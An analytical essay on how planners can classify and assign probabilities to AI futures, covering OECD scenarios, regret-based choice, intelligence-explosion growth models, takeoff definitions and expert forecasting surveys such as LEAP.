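The OECD scenarios by Hobbs and colleagues differ mainly in how fast AI progresses up to 2030. In "Progress Stalls", the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025, though companies keep finding new uses for them. The historical parallel is passenger aircraft, whose speed rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. In "Progress Slows", AI is a useful assistant for well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, but people still set the tasks and review important decisions. In "Progress Continues", AI can carry out many month-long professional tasks on a computer with only high-level direction, though it still has trouble learning as it works. In "Progress Accelerates", AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and can revise its own strategy when circumstances change, while most robots still lag behind human workers.

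By Wack's standard this is close to a first-generation set, since everyone who follows AI knows that progress might speed up or slow down. The OECD team usefully adds reasons for and against each speed. Progress could stall because larger models bring smaller gains, because developers run short of data, computing power or money, or because no new methods appear, as in the "winters" that followed earlier AI booms. Against this, the team writes that some useful new methods are likely to appear by 2030, which is a statement about probability even though the paper declines to give probabilities.

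Hobbs and colleagues decline to assign probabilities to their scenarios because the experts they consulted disagreed widely and had little confidence in their own predictions. The team interviewed nine experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and asked a larger OECD expert group to review the scenarios. Some experts thought that AI could plausibly surpass human abilities by 2030, while others doubted that it would even match them within decades. The team decided that the evidence could not rule out any of the four scenarios, and that accurate likelihoods would be difficult to assign. The team does not claim that the four scenarios cover every plausible future. For example, progress might be rapid until 2027 and then stop.

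Yet when the interviewers asked the experts what level of performance they expected in 2030, the answers matched "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues". This forecast without numbers suggests that the middle two scenarios are likelier than the outer two. But a reader can't tell whether the outer two together have a 5% or a 40% chance, and those figures could justify very different budgets. The OECD could have asked each expert for odds and published the spread without endorsing an average, which would have shown the disagreement more clearly than the word "plausible" does.

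When scenarios run in a line from slow to fast, readers can easily mistake the middle one for the forecast and ignore the ends. Using an even number of scenarios is a common precaution because it leaves no single one in the middle, but it helps little when experts expect one of the middle two. Readers can reasonably think those two more likely, but they make a mistake if they prepare only for them. Sarma and colleagues warn planners against settling on comfortable futures that seem probable.

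Scenario writers can make this mistake less tempting by varying several things at once, so that the scenarios don't fall along a single scale. GO-Science does this, although it also groups its five scenarios by speed, with continued progress in the middle. Wack's remedy was more aggressive. He included the future managers already expected, because they would have rejected a set without it, and then showed them everything that had to go right for it to happen. An AI planner could do the same with "Progress Slows" by listing what would have to hold back computing power, new methods and AI's own contribution to research, all before 2030.

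### Choosing without agreed odds

The general argument for leaving out probabilities starts from deep uncertainty. Forecasters often disagree about AI because they hold different theories of how it develops, and an average of their probabilities may match nobody's theory. Suppose that half of them expect AI to automate AI research soon and give AGI by 2030 a 90% chance, while the other half think that current methods are near their limits and give it 10%. The average, 50%, might be a fair price for a bet, but a planner who reads it as a sign of moderately fast progress will prepare for a world that neither group expects. Writing a separate scenario for each theory would let the planner consider both.

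Deep uncertainty about AI can shrink, so GO-Science goes too far in claiming that uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by collecting more data. New data on AI capabilities and adoption were among its main reasons for replacing its own scenarios after less than three years. People who will not assign probabilities today may be able to do so later.

Until then, planners need a way to choose without odds, and one option is to compare regrets. The regret of an option in a given scenario is how much worse it does than the best option for that scenario. A cautious planner picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose a government is deciding how much capacity to build for retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI. These invented costs, in billions, cover both the programme and the harm from job losses:

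| Option | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 0 | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| Small programme that can expand | 10 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Large programme now | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If progress accelerates, the best option costs 40, so having no programme has a regret of 60. The small programme never costs over 10 more than the best option, and the planner can pick it without estimating probabilities. It also has the lowest average cost as long as neither slowing nor accelerating has a probability above two-thirds. People with very different expectations about AI could therefore agree on it.

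The method depends heavily on the list of scenarios. If someone adds an extreme future in which the three options cost 500, 400 and 100, the small programme's largest regret rises to 300 and the large programme becomes the cautious choice, even if the new scenario has a one-in-a-million chance. Planners who refuse to estimate odds must therefore choose carefully which futures to include, and it is hard to see how they could do that without some idea of likelihood.

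Sarma and colleagues draw their advice from defence planning. They want officials to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools" that help planners decide which futures to prepare for, rather than as a single date to plan around. They argue that officials should plan thoroughly for a conflict over Taiwan or another attack like that of September 11, 2001, even if it seems unlikely. Defence planners may debate the odds of such events, but they don't wait to agree on them. They look for contingencies that are plausible, would have serious consequences and would require preparation.

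This is good advice for deciding what to plan for, but it is less useful for deciding what to buy. A plan for a war over Taiwan costs little compared with the ships to fight it, so planners can afford to write many plans with only a vague sense of the odds. To decide how many ships to build, however, they have to compare the cost of a precaution with the probability and size of a loss. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they concede that someone who points only to the harm of being unprepared can justify almost any level of spending.

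They propose separating policies that are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems, from policies that make sense only on a particular timeline, such as strict safety requirements in the near term. Officials should state openly which timeline a policy assumes and agree on triggers for reconsidering it. Different policies need different evidence. Security measures should depend on what AI systems can do in tests before release, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can wait until there are measurable job losses, if the government has already built the means to deliver it. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

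Sarma and colleagues suggest, for example, that planners revisit their longer timelines when AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own. That trigger is concrete but hard to check, because METR calls its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and two working weeks are 80 hours.

They also advise against making triggers automatic. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered tests that researchers meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. When AI crosses a threshold, people dispute what it means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. But a trigger that commits nobody to anything is easy to ignore. At least two-thirds of Shell's critical decision centres failed to act on scenarios of an oil crisis that was only a year away.

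## The case for classifying by regime or phase

In 2027, it may be hard to tell which of the OECD's scenarios the world is in. "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues" both describe AI systems that take on longer tasks each year, and a reader could find news to support either. But in an annex, Hobbs and colleagues give each scenario a numerical rule. They start from METR's seven-month doubling time for the length of software tasks AI systems can complete. In "Progress Continues" the doubling time stays the same. In "Progress Slows" each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and in "Progress Accelerates" each takes 10% less time. In "Progress Stalls" task length doubles once more and then stops growing.

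The rules for slowing, steady and accelerating progress describe regimes. A regime has a boundary set by a mechanism or a threshold, whereas many details of a story can change without making it a different story. Here the boundary depends on whether doubling times are getting longer or shorter. People who disagree about what AI will do to jobs or wars can still agree on which regime a set of measurements fits. The approach appeals to economists who study how AI speeds up AI research, because they can ask which regime holds without first agreeing on a date for AGI.

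### One rule, three kinds of growth

Suppose the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes q times as long as the last. The time needed for n doublings is

7 + 7q + 7q² + … + 7qⁿ⁻¹ = 7(1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q) months

If q is below 1, qⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total never exceeds 7/(1 − q). For q = 0.9 that limit is 70 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into less than six years, so on paper task length passes every finite value before the 70 months are up. If q is exactly 1, n doublings take 7n months and growth is exponential. If q is above 1, the total has no limit. Solving the formula for n then shows that after t months task length has grown by a factor of

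(1 + (q − 1)t / 7)^(ln 2 / ln q)

This is a power law. For q = 1.3 the exponent is about 2.6, so in the long run doubling the time elapsed makes tasks about six times longer. The three values of q are the OECD's, and they lead to very different growth in task length:

| Rule | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating (q = 0.9) | × 3.4 | × 116 | × 360,000 |
| Exponential (q = 1) | × 3.3 | × 35 | × 380 |
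| Slowing (q = 1.3) | × 3.0 | × 12 | × 29 |

After a year the fastest path is only about 15% ahead of the slowest, and METR's measurements of a single model are far too uncertain to detect a gap that small. Yet by the fifth year a planner who assumed the wrong regime would be far off. Planners who rely on measurements of task length will learn the regime late, and anyone who wants earlier notice would need to study what drives the growth.

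The regime doesn't determine the date either. Hobbs and colleagues call their 10% figure "relatively arbitrary". They calculate that the AI of "Progress Accelerates" would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if each came 3% faster, and in 2037 with no acceleration.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined that computers would double in speed in two years, and that AI researchers running on them would then need one year for the next doubling, six months for the one after, and so on. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last (q = 0.5), infinitely many would fit into four years. Nobody takes that infinity literally, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains one thing that would prevent it. Developers have to build each AI system before it can help with the next, so AI systems improve in steps. If a step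 always takes at least a week, only finitely many steps fit into 70 months, and each adds a finite amount. Progress could still grow faster than any exponential, and Ord regards this as the normal form of such rapid progress.

### When AI does the research

AI research might enter the accelerating regime if AI systems did the research themselves. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, model this with an equation that economists use for technological progress. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour:

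growth rate of A = E^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If a constant number of people do the research, the growth rate falls as A rises. Once AI does all of it, better software has the same effect as hiring. A system that needs half the computing power can run as twice as many copies on the same chips. E is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to

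A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up if r = λ/β is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Ajeya Cotra's names for the two outcomes, "foom" and "fizzle".

In this model, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so each doubling takes q = 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives central estimates for three fields of AI, which Chan and colleagues average to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. This makes q 0.76. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months, and AI developers then need about five weeks for what would take a year at today's pace. Two months later, A becomes infinite in the model. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below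 1, because computation has physical limits.

The value of r determines the regime but not the speed. Halving both λ and β would leave r unchanged, but q would rise to 0.87 and the tenfold speed-up would take 32 months. There is some reason to suspect that λ is smaller. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, whereas Ord and most economists cap λ at 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work.

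### Estimates of r

When research effort and software efficiency both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts annual growth at 0.92 for the efficiency of running AI models and 0.86 for research staff, both in natural logarithms, which gives an r of 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research effort thus makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 needed to keep progress from slowing. Tadepalli also lists earlier estimates, including one by Davidson and Houlden and one by Erdil and colleagues:

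| What the estimate covers | Source | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | about 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
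| Running AI models | Tadepalli, 2026 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Five of the six ranges include 1. The data behind them are also poor, as Ho and Whitfill say of their own. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published in each field, which misses anyone in a neighbouring field whose ideas helped. Chan and colleagues point to a bias that would make r look too high. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have come from more chips. But most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make r look too low.

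Tadepalli thinks a single r leaves out part of the problem. The usual model implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, developers spread the same chips over more tasks and gain no extra labour. Self-sustaining acceleration requires a return above 1 on both. The estimated capability return is 3.45, well above 1, but its 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. In simulations that varied all the inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases.

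These estimates mostly concern a future in which AI does all or nearly all of the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration with people still involved. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. By their calculation, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The gain has been about 9% since coding agents launched, so the boundary has not been crossed, but the gain has been rising.

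### Does scarce computing power hold growth back?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A million AI researchers who shared the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to test whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. The answer depended on how they modelled an experiment. In one version, extra researchers can make up for the shortage, but if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips. The data are too limited to show which version is right.

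Chan and colleagues find evidence on both sides. Developers already use very small models to predict how much larger ones will perform, and AI researchers might get better at this. But the value of some of the best ideas becomes clear only in large training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large runs much more than small ones.

The supply of chips may also grow. Cunningham and colleagues add a loop in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips. This loop is slower because companies have to build factories and data centres, but it could keep progress accelerating when software alone would not, so a planner who considers only r could miss this possibility.

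### Fast and slow takeoff

People often classify AI futures by the speed of "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines the speeds by calendar time. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different test in 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If the one-year doubling comes first, takeoff is fast. Even slow takeoff is dramatic by this definition, because output that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, compared with about 3% in recent decades.

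The takeoff labels don't match each other or the growth regimes. Suppose the doubling time of world output fell from 24 years to 12, then 6, 3 and 1.5. Growth would be accelerating, with a q of 0.5, yet Christiano would call the takeoff slow. An official who hears that experts expect a slow takeoff needs to ask whose definition they are using, because the phrase could mean a century of gradual change or a few years of unprecedented growth.

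Christiano's definition is more useful for planning than Bostrom's, because a four-year doubling would be visible in economic statistics before the one-year doubling began, while nobody can apply Bostrom's until takeoff is over. But research on algorithms might speed up for some time before the effect appeared in those statistics. This could happen in the "narrow" acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms, a task whose results a computer can check, but improves more slowly at most other work.

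### Phases with actions attached

Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of any AI capability into three stages. The capability exists once one system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. It is deployed when widely used products or workflows include it. Transformation begins when the capability measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security.

The stages help people sort forecasts and explain some apparent disagreements. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because one is forecasting capability and the other transformation. The gap between stages is hard to predict from history. American factories saw productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after they began to adopt it, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues don't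 say how large an effect on jobs would count as transformation, so two officials using their scale could easily disagree about whether it had begun.

AI companies use narrower thresholds and attach actions to them, much as famine monitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a specified dangerous capability, such as the ability to give serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, whether or not the model is AGI. Anthropic's policy also treats the ability to do AI research autonomously as a threshold, so in that case the phase scale and the regime models mark the same change.

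A company that uses such a scale doesn't need to forecast when a model will cross a threshold, but it does need to recognise when one has, which can be difficult. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of safeguards without having established that the model needed them, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone trying to make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. This was a judgement about likelihood, but Anthropic could test the model, which made the judgement far easier than one about the AI of 2035. The companies also assess their own models and lose money if safeguards delay a release. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring outside evaluators to test systems before companies use them internally.

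### What to watch, and when rules of thumb fail

A regime model links the outcome to quantities people can measure, so a planner can see which developments would change the forecast. A planner who has only a 40% forecast of AGI by 2032 can watch for new forecasts, but can't tell from the number which developments would change it.

Tadepalli used the simulations to find which measurement would most reduce uncertainty about whether acceleration can sustain itself. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. Learning the growth rate of METR's time horizon, which planners and journalists follow closely, would remove almost none, because it matters for the capability return, which is probably high enough already. The ranking depends on Tadepalli's model, which leaves out the chips that experiments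 need, but it gives funders a clear reason to pay for better data on efficiency.

The missing data are mostly inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI labour, and what share of research contributions comes from AI. Anthropic has published a figure of this kind, reporting that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

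Planners can also use classification to see when a familiar rule will stop working. For example, a government might assume that a rival seven months behind in AI is a close competitor. Under exponential growth with a seven-month doubling time, the rival's systems always handle tasks half as long as the leader's. If each doubling instead takes 90% as long as the last (q = 0.9), the leader's tasks are 3.4 times as long as the rival's after three years and 33 times as long after five, although the rival is still seven months behind. An arms-control agreement that relied on rough parity could then fail without either side breaking it. Even an accurate forecast of when the leader will reach AGI would not show how this gap grows.

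### When nobody knows the regime

The main objection to classification is that forecasters still have to assign a probability to each regime. Because most estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, a planner who wants to know which regime AI research will enter needs the odds. Ord, who studies these regimes closely, still gave a likelihood when he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improving AI probably won't lead to an explosion of capability, though it might.

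The objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on the decision. If a precaution is worth its cost whenever the chance of self-sustaining acceleration is above 5%, people who put that chance at 20% and at 80% can both support it. If the precaution costs ten times as much, the threshold is 50%, and current research can't settle whether the chance is that high. Tadepalli's 49% doesn't settle it either, because Tadepalli warns that the figure is a share of simulated cases and not the probability of an explosion.

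The boundary can also look more important than it is, because AI research would change very little as r passed 1, unlike water turning turbulent in a pipe. Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. In a year, AI software improves by a factor of 6.7 if r is 1.05 and by 6.0 if r is 0.95. The first case is classified as an explosion and the second as a fizzle, yet a government would need nearly the same plans for that year. r can also move from one side of 1 to the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up the parts of research it is good at until the other parts limit progress. For example, if the basic routines that run on a chip already use half of its capacity, AI can make them at most twice as fast.

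For near-term plans, the size of r matters more than the regime label, but for later ones planners need a probability for each regime. These probabilities may be easier to improve than a forecast of when AGI will arrive. In Tadepalli's simulations, acceleration sustains itself in none of the cases in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The 49% therefore reflects a lack of evidence more than chance, and an official facing an expensive decision has good reason to pay to measure efficiency progress first.

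## Attaching probabilities to scenarios

Some forecasters think planners should use scenarios and probabilities together. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021), first published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020, argues that scenarios are too broad and forecasts too narrow to guide a decision.

One proposal is for planners to write the scenarios first, then look for events that could happen within a few years and would be more likely if the world were heading toward a particular scenario. Skilled forecasters then estimate how likely each event is. Each question has to pass a "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will a clash with the Chinese navy kill at least two Americans by December 31?" passes, but "Will China threaten US interests?" is too vague.

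Scoblic and Tetlock apply the method to four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, which range from "Triumphant China" to "Imploding China". They propose a cluster of questions for the triumphant scenario. Will China control Itu Aba, a Taiwanese-held island in the South China Sea, at the end of 2020? Will its economy grow by more than 10% in 2023? When will its state television network overtake Voice of America among African viewers? If forecasters raised the probability for Itu Aba from 10% to 20%, the US Navy could use that information immediately. If every forecast in the cluster moved in the same direction, US policymakers might rethink their strategy decades before 2050.

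Intelligence agencies have watched for warning signs since the early 1960s, when US analysts listed actions, such as large troop manoeuvres, that might precede a Soviet-bloc attack. But analysts with a scenario in mind tend to see evidence for it, and they often can't tell which events matter. Precise forecasting questions leave less room to interpret events as support for that scenario, and a varied cluster of questions keeps analysts from relying too much on one sign. Forecasts can also give a warning before the predicted event happens.

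### How much a sign can tell

Bayes' rule shows how far a sign E should shift a planner between two scenarios, S₁ and S₂:

new odds = old odds × P(E | S₁) / P(E | S₂)

Suppose a planner thinks accelerating AI progress is half as likely as steady progress, and that some sign has a 60% chance of appearing under acceleration and a 20% chance under steady progress. If the sign appears, the odds of acceleration triple and its probability rises from 33% to 60%. If it doesn't appear, the odds halve and the probability falls to 20%.

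Dramatic signs are usually less useful. Suppose China had a 5% chance of seizing Itu Aba by the end of 2020 if it was on course for triumph, and a 1% chance otherwise. A seizure would have multiplied the odds of triumph by five. Taiwan still held the island at the end of 2020, which would have lowered the odds by only about 4% (0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.96). A cluster of such questions would almost always leave planners' estimates nearly unchanged.

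Planners can also count the same evidence several times. Three signs that each double the odds of a scenario together multiply them by eight if the signs are independent within each scenario. If all three follow from one cause, such as a sudden fall in the price of chips, they should count as little more than one sign.

The harder problem is that nobody can score the 5% and the 1%. Scoblic and Tetlock break scenarios into short-range questions because even the best forecasters do little better than chance three to five years ahead. Forecasters find out within months whether China took the island, but someone still has to judge what taking it in 2020 would imply about 2050, and that judgement spans thirty years.

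RAND and Metaculus turned the idea into a procedure in *Integrated strategic forecasting*. Planners split each scenario into the forces behind it, split those into observable signals, and rewrite the signals as forecasting questions. They keep the questions whose answers would most help decision-makers. When an answer contradicts an important assumption, they revise the scenarios. Planners who skip this step will use each surprise to choose among their existing scenarios, even when it suggests that all of them are wrong.

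### Five worlds and a question that closes in 2049

In April 2023 two theoretical computer scientists published *Five Worlds of AI*, a classification of AI futures to which forecasters later assigned probabilities. Aaronson and Barak first ask whether AI progress will stall. If it does, the result is "AI-Fizzle", in which AI's promise, like nuclear power's, remains mostly unrealised. If it doesn't, they ask whether civilisation will recognisably continue. If so, the result is either "Futurama", in which AI matters as much as the Industrial Revolution did and most people benefit, or "AI-Dystopia", in which similar technology brings mass surveillance, job losses and a tiny rich elite. If not, AI improves itself without human help and either looks after people like a benevolent god ("Singularia") or wipes them out ("Paperclipalypse").

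The essay is modeled on a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo on five possible worlds in the theory of computation. Impagliazzo's worlds correspond to mutually exclusive mathematical conjectures, so we already live in one of them but don't know which. Aaronson and Barak warn that their own scenarios are different because the future could mix them, fit none of them, or move from one to another, and they decline to give probabilities. When the physicist John Preskill asked where a future full of cyborgs belonged, Aaronson replied that it could fall under Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one considers being a cyborg heaven, hell or neither.

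Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) opened in January 2024. In October 2025, its 245 forecasters gave 29.9% to Futurama, 26.3% to AI-Dystopia and 18.3% to Singularia, leaving about a quarter for everything else. The question closes on December 30, 2049, and Metaculus plans to resolve it two days later.

These percentages are hard to interpret. Aaronson and Barak point out that some people might call a future Futurama while others call the same future AI-Dystopia, so a forecaster has to predict the values of whoever judges the outcome as well as the events. The combined 56% for the two scenarios is easier to interpret because they share the same technical assumptions. It is roughly the chance that AI transforms society without ending civilisation as we know it. The nearly even split between the two scenarios could reflect doubt about what will happen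 or about how it will be judged.

The possibility of extinction also distorts the numbers. Suppose a forecaster gives Paperclipalypse 20% and Futurama 24%. If Paperclipalypse happens, nobody will be around to score the forecast. In the remaining 80% of cases, Futurama has a 30% chance (24/80), so a forecaster who cares only about the score should announce 30% instead of 24%.

Some readers objected that the five worlds classify futures by their outcomes rather than their causes. Two futures could be identical until a single decision by one person, yet end up in different worlds. A planner therefore has little to watch for to tell whether Futurama or AI-Dystopia is coming, whereas the regime models of AI research at least include measurable quantities.

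The classification helps explain why people talk past each other. One reader of the essay observed that some people who worry about AI are choosing between Futurama and AI-Dystopia and others between Singularia and Paperclipalypse, so they want different things from government. For the first pair, Aaronson and Barak favour antitrust and open-science rules that stop a few companies or states from gathering too much power. They think ordinary rules would delay Paperclipalypse by a few years at most, and that perhaps only a worldwide, militarily enforced halt could prevent it. But they write that the practical impact of regulation depends largely on which worlds we consider most likely. A government that wanted to use the five worlds would therefore need probabilities, which the essay does not give.

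### Predicting what experts will say in 2030

Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute tried to pose a similar question in a form whose answers could be scored. In June 2025 it launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of monthly surveys of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Most LEAP questions are about things anyone can check, such as electricity use, and the outcomes of some are already known.

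One question described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can slowly unload some dishwashers. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outperforms any human software engineer and finishes years of research in days or weeks. The moderate scenario lies between them.

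There will be no official measure in 2030 of whether progress was "rapid", so the institute asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality. Researchers call this intersubjective resolution, because the later opinion of a group settles the question. Unlike the teams in reciprocal scoring, this group will have seen what happened. The average expert predicted that 28% of panellists would choose slow progress and 23% would choose rapid progress.

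The institute first reported these figures as probabilities, such as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate is 90% likely to win the election.

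The institute scores these answers by squared error, so a panellist's best answer is the expected share:

P(rapid) × share if rapid + P(not rapid) × share if not rapid

Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to recognise it if it comes, and 15% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. Her best answer is 21.5%. A colleague gives rapid progress a 25% chance and also expects 80% to recognise it, but thinks only 2% would choose it wrongly. His best answer is also 21.5%. Anyone who read their answers as probabilities of rapid progress would think they agreed. It's also doubtful that everyone answered the question as written, since at least one respondent later admitted that he had answered as if it were about his own probability.

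A member of the institute's team replied that the results could still be read as the probability that each scenario would best match reality, and promised to add the words "best match". By December 2 the institute had gone further and rewritten the finding as a prediction about what 23% of panellists would say.

Bouchard also objected that panellists could not answer "none of these", so the 28% for slow progress includes futures in which AI stalls completely. Another objection was that the slow scenario was so advanced that putting it at the bottom of the scale would raise everyone's expectations. That objection now looks weak for software. METR put the 50% time horizon at 12 hours in February 2026, so AI systems were probably close to the slow scenario's software standard nearly five years early. The same is not true of the scenario's household robots.

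Wording can change answers. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the same institute in which the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

A later survey, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), asked directly for probabilities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, respondents read the same kind of scenarios and estimated how likely an expert panel was to judge each the best match. Economists gave slow progress 38.6% on average, moderate 47.4% and rapid 14.0%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 12.6%. Both figures for rapid progress are well below LEAP's 23%, but the respondents were different people, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes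 from the wording of the question.

### What would follow from rapid progress

The surveyed economists also gave conditional forecasts, which let a planner separate disagreement about how capable AI will become from disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy. A single number combines the two. The 69 economists' median forecast for US growth in 2045–2049 was 2.5% a year overall and 3.5% if AI progress is rapid by 2030. That difference would make the economy about 25% larger by 2050. The economists also expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force by then if progress is rapid, compared with 59.2% if it is slow.

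The range around the median forecast is wider than the gap between the scenarios. The typical economist gave a 10th percentile of 1% and a 90th percentile of 7% for growth in 2045–2049 under rapid progress. Karger and colleagues calculate that people disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect highly capable AI to have different effects, and much less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. For example, if rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, an economist who doubles its probability from 14% to 28% should raise the overall growth forecast by only about 0.14 points. Raising the growth expected under rapid progress from 1% to 7% would change the forecast far more. Economists who expected little effect often pointed to the decades that electricity took to raise productivity.

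LEAP asked about dangers in its ninth survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median experts' forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) were:

| Forecast | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
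| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| US cybercrime losses in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| US cybercrime losses in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Suppose a precaution is justified only if the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is above 5%. It would then be justified under rapid progress but not under slow progress, so the decision depends on how likely each is. If we treat every other future as slow, which understates the risk, the overall chance is 2% plus 8 percentage points times the probability of rapid progress. This exceeds 5% only if the probability of rapid progress is above 37.5%, and the economists' estimate is 14%.

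These forecasts don't show that a government could cut the risk from 10% to 2% by slowing AI down. Worlds with rapid progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways, as Karger and colleagues warn about their own results. For instance, companies may race ahead because governments are weak, and weak governments would also handle a crisis badly. A planner who wants to know what a slowdown would achieve needs a forecast conditional on the policy itself.

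The cybercrime figures come closest to what Scoblic and Tetlock had in mind. The FBI, which publishes such totals regularly, counted nearly $21 billion in losses for 2025. A 2026 total of $31 billion would be weak evidence that the world is heading for rapid rather than slow progress, since losses can rise for many other reasons, but planners would know the total years before 2030.

Most of the forecasts in the table will never be scored. A forecast that depends on rapid progress becomes void if progress is moderate or slow, which the economists consider 86% likely.

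### Which signs would settle an argument

In August 2025 METR published a small pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute on which test results would change forecasters' minds. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The study measured progress by "effective compute", which counts both additional computing power and better algorithms. A developer who uses twice the computing power, with algorithms that need half as much for the same result, has four times the effective compute. Progress would count as three times faster if effective compute grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

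The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When METR asked them to suppose that AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, narrowing the gap from 12 points to 2.5. Success on METR's day-long research tasks would have persuaded hardly anyone, because many of the forecasters already expected it by 2027. Good signs for a question cluster are therefore ones that at least one side doesn't already expect.

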